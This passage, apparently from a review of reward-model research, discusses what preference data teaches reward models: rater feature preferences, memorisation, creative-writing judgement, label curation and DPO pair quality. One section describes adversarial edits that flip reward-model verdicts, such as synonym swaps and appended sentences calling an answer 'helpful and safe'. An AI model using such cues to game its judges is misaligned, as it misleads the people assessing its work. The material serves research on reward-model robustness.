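In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such features automatically. For each pair of outputs, they subtracted one output's embedding from the other's, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a larger set, in this case about four of 32.

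At this stage each feature was only a pattern of numbers. To name it, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the outputs. A smaller model then used GPT-5's description to judge 300 other pairs. If its judgements did not match the feature's values, the researchers discarded the feature.

Finally, they estimated how each remaining feature affected raters' choices:

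$$P(A > B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the difference between the outputs on feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. Including $\ell$ adjusts $\beta_j$ for length, so a feature doesn't get credit merely for being common in long answers.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model they trained for comparison averaged 0.766. On average, the features accounted for 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, raters had also given written reasons for their choices. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen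 inactive features.

A few features per pair can therefore explain most of a reward model's predictions on such requests. Some of these features, such as answering directly and giving specific details, are reasonable parts of a standard. Others, such as headings and bullet points, may help the reader or only make an answer look organised. The remaining third of the improvement could come from finer judgements of quality or from cues the method missed.

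### Raters who wanted different things

Raters favoured very different features in different datasets. The table shows some of these features and how much each changes an output's predicted chance of winning when length is held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the output | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
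| HH-RLHF | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement, not guidance | +10 |

Visitors to LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, strongly disliked refusals, while the raters for HH-RLHF preferred outputs that turned down unethical requests. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users liked answers that took a critical stance, but raters in Community Alignment, a dataset about users' values, did not. Developers often combine several datasets to train one reward model, which can separate the conflicting standards only if something in the prompts or outputs indicates which group is judging.

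Raters within a dataset disagreed too. In Community Alignment, most people preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. They also found that some preferences varied with raters' country, gender and politics. A reward model that scores responses the same way for everyone would favour lists even for people who prefer paragraphs. Learning only each rater's preference between lists and paragraphs, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions by up to 1.1%.

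The result for sustainability shows how a reward model could learn the wrong standard from sensible judgements. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, and the raters seem to have penalised the irrelevance. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who want advice about it.

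### Reversing the labels on harmful pairs

Movva and colleagues used the preference against refusals on LMArena to test whether changing the labels would change the reward model. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one output correctly refused a harmful request, the other often complied with unsafe content, and most voters chose the unsafe output.

The researchers trained a reward model on the LMArena data and tested it on RewardBench 2. It answered 8.9% of the safety questions correctly, while guessing would have scored 25%. They then reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model. With 1,000 labels reversed, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in the other skills tested. RewardBench 2 is an imperfect measure, since *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found surface features in it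 that correlate with the labels, but this is unlikely to explain so large a change.

The original model scored well below chance because it had learned the voters' preferences. Reversing the labels replaced the voters' standard with the researchers' on these pairs. The reversal worked because a short description was enough to identify the faulty pairs and the researchers were confident that the voters were wrong. Both conditions would be harder to meet for dull writing.

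### What reward models memorise

A reward model can rank a pair correctly because it has learned something general, or because it has memorised that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues measured the difference by training the same model 25 times on different parts of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other five. They defined memorisation as the difference between two average probabilities:

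$$M = \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair in training}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid \text{pair held out}]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives to the rater's choice. If $p$ averages 0.9 when the pair is in the training data and 0.4 when it is not, memorisation is 0.5, and the model has learned nothing general that would favour that choice. If $p$ averages 0.9 in both cases, the model can favour the rater's choice without training on the pair.

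They applied this to Community Alignment and to PRISM, a dataset in which users discussed values and controversial topics with 21 language models. They then asked which features of a pair predicted how much the model memorised it.

In PRISM, the most important feature was which language models wrote the outputs. Reward models learned to favour the style of certain language models, usually the ones people liked. When a less popular model gave the better answer, the reward model did much worse unless it had trained on that pair.

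Similarly, the reward models favoured longer and more complex outputs on new pairs. When a short output had won, they tended to rank the pair correctly only after training on it. In PRISM, the pairs that the models memorised most had brief winners, some of them a single word. The models also had to memorise many pairs in which a refusal had won. A model that ranks its training pairs correctly can thus appear to have learned when a short answer is better, but still favour longer answers on new prompts.

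All the outputs in Community Alignment came from one language model, so a reward model could not learn to prefer one model's style over another's. But reward models did much worse on held-out choices by users with no more than secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues regard this as memorisation of how the dataset was put together. These users may instead have wanted something different from the rest, in which case a model trained mostly on other people's choices would predict theirs badly even if it relied on no surface cues.

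The reward models also memorised pairs in which the user had a strong preference, although these should be the easiest to learn from general patterns. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a model would do better to memorise close calls. They suggest that training favours easy pairs because, once a model ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap between the two scores is a safe way to reduce the loss. In PRISM, however, the training formula included the strength of the preference, so it directly encouraged wider gaps on these pairs. The same result in Community Alignment is better evidence, because the formula used there did not include preference strength.

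Agreement with the user mattered little in either dataset, although it had been one of the best predictors in HH-RLHF. This suggests that the importance of a surface cue may depend on the dataset. The main experiments used a model with one billion parameters, but a scaled-down version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are correlations, and showing that a feature causes memorisation would require changing that feature directly.

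### Verdicts that small edits can reverse

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* looked for cues in existing pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for edits that reverse a reward model's ranking without changing the substance of the outputs. The researchers started with pairs that the model ranked correctly. They calculated which words most influenced the score, had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, and repeated this until the model scored the worse output higher.

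Researchers also tried adding a sentence to each output. In one example, about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776 to July 4. It switched to July 4 after the researchers added a warning to the August 2 answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a statement to the July 4 answer that it was helpful and safe.

These methods could reverse the verdicts of four reward models. Two were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers had curated 26 million pairs, so careful curation on that scale did not remove the weakness. The researchers selected only pairs that the models had ranked correctly, then searched for edits that would reverse the verdict, so the results don't show how often ordinary rewording would do so. The judge of philosophical arguments described earlier gave nearly the same ratings after ordinary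 rewrites, but that is a much easier test.

Whether the added sentences are irrelevant is also debatable. A reader who doesn't know the date might reasonably trust an answer less if it comes with a warning. A competent rater would check the date and ignore the warning, but a reward model without reliable information about the date may be using the only evidence available. The synonym edits are a cleaner test in principle, though some changed the tone as well as the words. In one example, the edit put a breezy "Wow" into a sympathetic reply to a heavy drinker.

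The researchers then trained a small correction to the reward score on examples of these edits. On the HH-RLHF pairs, it restored the right verdict in 81% to 100% of cases with added sentences, depending on the model, but in only 21% to 65% of cases with synonyms. The added sentences followed a few templates, while the synonyms differed from one pair to the next. A cue that takes a consistent form is evidently easier to correct than a general sensitivity to wording.

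### Creative writing without obvious errors

The evidence so far concerns ordinary chatbot answers, where a reward model can do fairly well by detecting errors, refusals and formatting. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when these features no longer distinguish the better output from the worse. It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese comparisons in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising.

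Two creative-writing instructors drafted the tasks, and 20 language models each wrote five texts for every task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or failure to follow the task. Eleven raters scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The raters had all passed a test of their ability to critique writing, then spent eight hours in training, where they studied the rubric, rated 50 practice texts and discussed their disagreements. A pair of texts entered the collection if at least two of three raters agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length or in other ways that might explain the choice.

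The researchers tested seven existing reward models on these pairs.

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
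| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The scalar models averaged 52.7% across both languages, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The three generative models averaged about 67% in English and 62% in Chinese, which was about 15 and 9 points higher than the scalar models in those languages. Ying and colleagues contrast the scalar average with 81.8% for generative models, which is the best result of a single model in one language, and conclude that judging writing may require written reasoning.

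Even this smaller lead is weak evidence that written reasoning helps. All three generative models belong to one series, and they differ from the scalar models in their training as well as in how they give a verdict. The two generative models with seven billion parameters are 25 points apart in English, which is more than the gap between the generative and scalar averages. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, did better in English than one of the generative models and as well as another. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, and RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6%, so it had learned something relevant even though the scalar average doesn't show it.

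The results also probably contain an error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres, which is very improbable for two different models. If one row is a copy of the other, the collection has English results for only three scalar models. AceMath was also built to judge mathematics, so its failure on fiction and poetry is weak evidence about reward models in general.

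The researchers also asked 14 general language models, which had not been trained as reward models for this task, to choose the text with more creativity, style and emotional effect. These models averaged 53.9%, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. The success of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B must therefore depend at least partly on something other than reasoning, such as its training data.

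Scores also varied widely between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, while Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8% on Chinese poetry. These percentages are consistent with about 11 poetry pairs and 13 role-playing pairs, so AceMath-7B would have judged two poetry pairs correctly and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B nine. Differences based on so few pairs are poor evidence of how a model judges poetry.

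Some of the variation is probably real, though. Thirteen of the 14 general models scored below 50% on English scripts. There were only about 23 pairs of scripts, but if the models had been guessing independently, more of them should have scored above 50%. This suggests they shared a preference that the raters didn't have. In Chinese, o3's score on 600 pairs was also too far below 50% to be the result of guessing, so it may have been applying a standard or following a cue that the raters didn't use.

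The pairs are less closely matched than the description implies. The winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. A few very long winners account for much of this difference, since the medians were about 960 and 790, but a preference for length could still have helped some models. It seems to have helped the scalar models little, which is evidence against the idea that they mainly reward length. The losing texts may also have had faults other than a lack of taste. The typical losing Chinese text scored 1, the rubric's score for texts with awkward wording or a rigid template, and even for some in the wrong language.

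### Whether the datasets contained taste

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the raters on more than four fifths of the English pairs without having trained on their labels, which shows that a reward model can match such judgements. The results can't show whether its ability came from comparisons, from pretraining or from learning to reason. Still, its agreement with the raters is a serious difficulty for the view that comparisons cannot teach taste, and that training picks up errors, formatting and length, leaving a model with little basis for judgement when these no longer help. The scalar models' average and the memorisation of short winners do fit that view.

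The other reading is that the datasets never contained the relevant judgements. A reward model can learn a quality from a comparison only if the two outputs differ in it. If neither output has an original plot or a striking image, the rater's choice can't show that she values them. Movva and colleagues show how much these differences depend on where the outputs come from. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's outputs came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to express diverse values, and these differed more in content.

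On this reading, WritingPreferenceBench measures whether reward models happen to share the standard of 11 trained raters. None of the models had been trained on those raters' judgments, and the scalar models were not instructed to favour originality over competence. Many readers would prefer a clear product manual to a surprising one. A reward model trained on those readers' preferences would score badly on this benchmark even if it had learned their standard perfectly.

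*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a simple classifier can predict qualities such as harmlessness, correctness and coherence from a model's internal representation of an output, without changing the model. Accuracy across six qualities averaged 75.2% for an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 77.9% and 79.6% for two reward models built on Llama 3.1. Most of the information was available without reward-model training. The largest gain was in harmlessness, from 80.4% to as much as 90.9%, while correctness rose only from 69.4% to 72.6% at best. These results give some indirect support to the idea that training strengthens whatever the comparisons emphasise. However, a classifier can find information that doesn't affect the reward score, and none of the six qualities was originality or style.

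The second reading explains the writing results better, because most of the models' training data probably contained little information about what these raters valued. Adding such judgements to the data may not be enough, though. The texts expert raters prefer may also be longer, or come mostly from one language model, and then the comparisons don't show which of these features mattered to the raters. Community Alignment had removed differences between language models, but its reward models still relied on other features of the dataset.

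A direct test would train a scalar and a generative version of the same model on labels from the writing raters, then compare them on genres left out of training and on pairs in which the shorter text won. If both stayed near chance on the new genres, that would support the first reading. If they improved on those genres but failed on the pairs with shorter winners, they would have learned to favor longer texts along with whatever they had learned about writing. The test might not need a large dataset, since the judge of philosophical arguments improved after training on only a few hundred ratings.

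## How the quality of the compared examples matters

If reward models judge creative writing badly because their training data contain few good judgements of it, better comparisons should help. A comparison can be better because its label is more accurate, because the two texts differ more in quality, or because the preferred text is itself better. A pair made up of a weak essay and a hopeless one can have an accurate label and a wide gap in quality, but neither essay is good. Shen, Sharma and Qin, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, also distinguish the noise in a dataset's labels from the information its pairs contain.

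### The accuracy of the labels

Random labeling errors narrow the gap between two outputs' scores. Suppose careful raters would choose one output over another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. If carelessness reverses a quarter of the labels at random, that output wins 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.25 = 69% of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.8. The better output still scores higher, as it would with any error rate below half. More comparisons can therefore make up for random errors, but not for errors that follow a pattern, such as those most raters share.

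*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the largest of these attempts to clean up labels. Its developers gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people checked some of the labels under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and have a language model run code, but they had to make the final decision themselves. The developers then tested a reward model on the checked pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, they took up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data, and they took fewer for pairs it got confidently right. Several language models voted on the labels for these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The developers ran this cycle eight times.

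Nobody checked labels by hand in the second stage. The developers kept pairs whose labels agreed with their best reward model so far, and used language models to decide the rest. They also filtered the pairs with a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. In the end they kept 26 million pairs.

Filtering pairs by a model's own judgments can remove the ones that would correct it, as the earlier example with length showed. Skywork's results suggest that this did not happen on a large scale. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge the substance of answers when their style varies. In its hardest condition, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama scored 86.5%, while the earlier open models in the comparison scored between 42% and 63%. A model of the same size built on Qwen3 and trained on the same pairs scored 70.1%, so the starting model also mattered.

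The developers measured the effect of curation on an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial reward model, but adding curated pairs improved it steadily. They also reversed the labels on pairs they had discarded because people or language models preferred the "rejected" output, then added those pairs back. This helped at every stage, and in the final version it raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

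Many of the discarded labels were evidently wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standard, since reversing them should have made little difference if most had been random choices between equally good outputs. Random errors also can't easily explain why 12 million extra pairs brought no improvement. Either the errors followed a pattern or the extra pairs contained little new information.

Human checking of the labels improved the reward model more when the checkers had more information and tools. In the first round, the developers compared three ways of checking, starting from a reward model with an average score of 71.0. When people saw only the conversation and the two outputs, the score rose to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when they also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed, and to 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools. Each method used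 a different set of pairs, and the choice of set could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from the first method may be chance, but the gain from the full protocol is too large for that. In a related test, filtering by language models without human-labelled examples added only 0.1 points.

Other public datasets may have similar problems. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check five widely used collections. In four of them, it agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. The remaining labels aren't necessarily wrong, since the reward model makes mistakes too, and even the trained raters in OpenAI's summarisation project agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time. Agreement was higher in the fifth collection, which contains only code, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature is easier to recognise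 than a dull explanation.

With code, researchers can also check labels by running the programs. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar reward model on pairs in which one program passed every test and the other failed at least one. They compared labels from verified tests with labels from automatically generated tests, which are more likely to miss mistakes. On one benchmark, policies wrote correct programs 16.0% of the time when their reward model was trained with verified tests and 11.6% of the time when it was trained with generated tests. Verified tests also led to better results on the other two benchmarks. The programming problems also differed, so label accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

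### The distance between the two texts

If a comparison only needs a correct label, neither text has to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can improve by learning from pairs in which even the preferred output is no better than what the model already writes. Imitating the preferred output would not help the model and might make it worse, but the model can still learn the direction of improvement from the difference between the two outputs, the "delta".

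Geng and colleagues tested this against the data for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o choose between them. Geng's team kept the prompts but took every preferred answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on each set of pairs.

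| Model | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, which wrote the preferred answers | 57.5 |
| Starting model | 57.2 |
| Trained on the Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |
| Trained on the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B | 63.4 |

The weak pairs worked as well as the strong ones, even though GPT-4o rated their preferred answers lower (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). Many of their labels may also have been wrong, since GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in only 80.5% of pairs. Yet training on GPT-4o's labels instead did no better, with an average of 62.9. In the Skywork results, by contrast, correcting labels helped a lot. The results may differ because the smaller model's occasional better answers were scattered across prompts, like the random errors in the earlier calculation.

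Like the hotel experiment, these experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), so they trained a policy directly, without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities supply the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. A reward model also learns only from differences between outputs, so it too should be able to learn from two weak texts. But the benchmark gains measure what the policy can write, not how accurately a reward model would rank new texts, and training may have brought out abilities the policy already had.

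Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for a simple classifier, a student that learns from two teachers. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a model's weights match the correct ones, from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect match. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers to the weaker teacher's can improve it if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0,$$

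where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, $\alpha_c$ to the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ to the weaker one. The term $s$ is large when the better teacher shares the student's errors more than the weaker teacher does. Suppose the student has an $\alpha$ of 0.8, which makes it about 80% accurate, and the teachers have 0.5 and 0.3, which makes them 67% and 60% accurate. The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve as long as $s$ is below 0.09. If the models have a thousand weights and their errors are unrelated, $s$ is typically only about 0.02.

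But language models' errors may well be related, since the models learn from much the same text. If the student already overrates long answers and the better teacher writes longer ones, $s$ may be large enough to make the student worse. The proof therefore doesn't rule out harm from a surface cue that the student and the better teacher share.

The two answers in each pair also have to differ enough in quality. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen models of seven sizes. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two of the datasets, which paired the 72-billion-parameter model's answers with those of the 32-billion and 14-billion models, made the policy worse than before training. During this training, the policy became less likely to write either answer, which Geng and colleagues suspect is particularly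 harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own. A separate reward model would not have this problem, because it only scores answers and does not write them.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied the distance between compared answers using the policy's own outputs. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, the one nearest the mean $\mu$, and those nearest one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ above and below it. They tried all 21 pairings on four models and measured the results with the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model.

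Training usually worked best when the preferred answer scored $\mu+2\sigma$ and the rejected answer scored $\mu-2\sigma$. With one Llama model, this pairing reached 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ reached only 34.6%. The highest-lowest pairs were the easiest to fit but gave worse results than the best pairing, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be bad in an unusual way that is easy to spot but does little to help tell ordinary answers apart.

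### The quality of the better text

A wider gap usually comes with a better preferred text, so researchers have to vary the two separately. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using the same starting model as Geng and colleagues. They scored several answers to each prompt with a reward model and labelled five of them from best to worst. On one dataset, when they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and improved the preferred answer from "low" to "best", the AlpacaEval 2 result rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best answer as the preferred one and lowered the rejected answer from "high" to "worst", the result rose only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

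They also built datasets that varied the gap while keeping the preferred answers the same, and others that varied the quality of the preferred answers while keeping the gap about the same.

| Average score of preferred answers | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

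The result depends on the score of the preferred answers and hardly on the gap in score between preferred and rejected answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred answers largely determines how well DPO works, which seems to contradict Geng and colleagues.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Geng and colleagues also found that improving the preferred answers helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, and made little difference after that. Some of the lower-scoring answers in the table may have been below that level. The effect also depends on the test. Between the two datasets with gaps of about 3.5, scores differed by 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 0.7 on a test of school mathematics. Higher-scoring answers may partly have taught the policy to write in a way that automatic judges score highly. Training on pairs from the two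 small Qwen models gave 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues reached by pairing the best answers with the worst, although the two projects used different prompts.

Pan and colleagues support their conclusion with a formula for the policy that DPO would ideally produce:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

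Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of an output among the preferred and the rejected answers. They point out that if $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, the ideal policy exactly matches the preferred answers. But developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, and the same formula then allows a policy to do much better than the preferred answers. Suppose 50% of the starting model's answers and 60% of the preferred answers are careful. With $\beta$ at 1, the trained policy gives careful answers 60% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of a careful answer are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives one 98% of the time.

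There is less evidence on separate reward models. Zhu and colleagues trained a second version of their reward model in which a program counted as good if it passed more than 70% of the tests, so some of the preferred programs contained mistakes. When the researchers used each version to choose the best of eight programs, the strict version averaged 42.9% and the looser one 42.4%. In reinforcement learning, the strict version averaged 38.6% and the looser one 37.9%, but the looser one did better on two of the four benchmarks. Imperfect examples lowered the averages only slightly here, although much worse ones might do more damage.

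Selecting only the best material can also leave too little variety. Djuhera and colleagues combined their five datasets and kept pairs with well-written prompts, labels that the independent reward model agreed with, and preferred answers that it scored fairly highly. A Llama model trained with DPO on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 on 14 benchmarks, barely more than the 54.0 it reached with the best original dataset. The researchers then restored 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, some with only average prompts. The score rose to 56.0, with 30% fewer pairs than the best original dataset. They also found that no single filter was enough on its own.

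### Work better than any exemplar

A policy improves as it trains, so a reward model may have to score work that is better than any example in its comparisons. It can score that work correctly if the features that made one example better than another still matter in the same way.

Suppose a reward model scores essays by how well the evidence supports their claims. It was trained only on comparisons between poor essays, with 1 unit of support, and middling ones, with 3. Raters chose the middling essay 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2, so the model gives each unit of support a weight of 1. Given a good essay with 5 units and an excellent one with 7, it will correctly rank the excellent one higher and predict that raters would choose it 88% of the time, even though its training included no good essays.

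In the next example, the same kind of training gives the wrong answer. Bad essays explain too little, and fair essays spell out every step. Excellent essays contain an original idea and leave out what the reader can work out alone. The model again trains only on bad and fair essays, so it learns a weight of 1 for explanation. The essays in each pair don't differ in originality, so the weight for originality stays at its initial value of zero.

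| Essay | Explanation | Originality | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Excellent | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the fair essay being better than the excellent one. All its training labels were correct and the essays in each pair differed widely in quality, but more pairs of the same kind would not help. A single comparison between a fair and an excellent essay could correct the ranking. With a training step of 0.1, it would lower the weight on explanation to 0.93 and raise the weight on originality to 0.29, just enough to put the excellent essay ahead. Good examples are therefore valuable for training a reward model, because some differences exist only between good texts and better ones.

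Pan and colleagues similarly argue that comparisons without high-quality answers may not determine the reward for such answers. They also claim to prove that DPO cannot change the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. This would be true if the model learned about each answer separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all answers, so training on some changes the probability of others.

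Training on comparisons can push a model far beyond the examples it was given. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, an answer counted as better the more sections with bold headings it had. Before training, a small Llama model wrote 5.9 such sections on average. After training by DPO to prefer answers with three sections to answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When it was trained to imitate the three-section answers instead, the average fell to 4.4. Nothing in the pairs indicated how many sections were too many, and a reward model that learned the same preference would give its highest scores to answers that nobody wants to read.

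Other results suggest that a model can do better than the examples it learned from. Geng and colleagues trained their larger starting model on answers from a Llama model that solved 75.7% of problems on the school mathematics test, and the starting model's own score rose from 76.0% to 81.5%. For separate reward models, the best evidence comes from *CodeScaler*. Zhu and colleagues took their comparisons from a policy with 8 billion parameters while it was learning to program, and it eventually averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks. A policy with 14 billion parameters averaged 43.4% when trained with the resulting reward model, compared with 39.1% when trained directly on test results. The reward model therefore helped train a better programmer than the one that had supplied its examples. But some of those examples were already fully correct, which is the highest standard these benchmarks measure.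 The larger policy improved by writing correct programs more often, and correctness is easier for a reward model to recognise than a kind of excellence missing from its examples.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider the top of the quality range the most important part. Their theoretical analysis attributes over-optimisation to reward models that cannot reliably tell excellent answers from great ones. An ordinary policy rarely writes excellent answers, so developers might collect them from stronger models or have weaker answers rewritten. Zhang and colleagues warn that simply training on these answers gives a reward that is wrong for the policy. The reward model might, for example, learn to recognise the stronger model's style, as the reward models trained on PRISM did.

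Comparisons between great and excellent texts are also the hardest to label. The gap is small, so raters disagree more often, and a filter that keeps only clear-cut pairs will remove many of these comparisons. Labeling errors may partly explain Xiao and colleagues' poor result with pairs from the top of the range, since a reward model supplied the labels and may often have put two good answers in the wrong order. The careful checking that gave Skywork its largest gain would probably help most with such pairs, though the Skywork developers did not test this separately.

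## Whether a reward model can judge better than its raters

When raters disagree, as they often do about the best texts, some of their labels must be wrong by any single standard. A reward model trained on those labels can still be right more often than the raters, as long as different raters make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the model will learn it.

### Random and shared errors

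Suppose that eleven raters each choose the better of two outputs 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75.$$

Now suppose that all the raters misjudge the same fifth of the pairs, perhaps because they overlook the same kind of flaw in fluent writing. On the other pairs, each is independently right 75% of the time. Every rater is still right 60% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, but the majority's accuracy can't exceed 80%, however many raters vote.

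| | Independent errors | Same fifth misjudged by all |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 60% | 60% |
| Two raters agree | 52% | 70% |
| Majority of 11 is right | 75% | 77% |
| Majority of 101 is right | 98% | 80% |

When raters share an error, they agree more often because they all get the same pairs wrong, so high agreement doesn't rule out shared errors. The raters of the philosophical arguments discussed earlier settled nearly all their large disagreements after hours of discussion, but an error they all made wouldn't have caused a disagreement. The estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on that dataset also came from disagreements between raters, so it accounts only for errors that differ between them.

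A reward model can average out random errors even when each pair has only one label. It applies the same weights to every pair, so opposite mistakes on similar pairs tend to cancel. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on data with some labels replaced at random. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. It fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when every label was random.

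Adding labels does not remove an error that raters share. If all raters prefer the worse output, more labels of the same kind only make the model more confident in the mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while labeling can cause such errors. These errors push labels in one direction on certain kinds of prompt, and raters who work under the same conditions may share them. The paper infers from other kinds of machine learning that a reward model would probably absorb the bias, and that a larger dataset would not reliably prevent this.

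### Beating a vote of experts

A trained model can beat a panel of experts without judging any single case better than they do, because the panel is small. Three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 65% of the time. A model that scores 71% beats that panel, but a majority of seven such raters would also score 71%.

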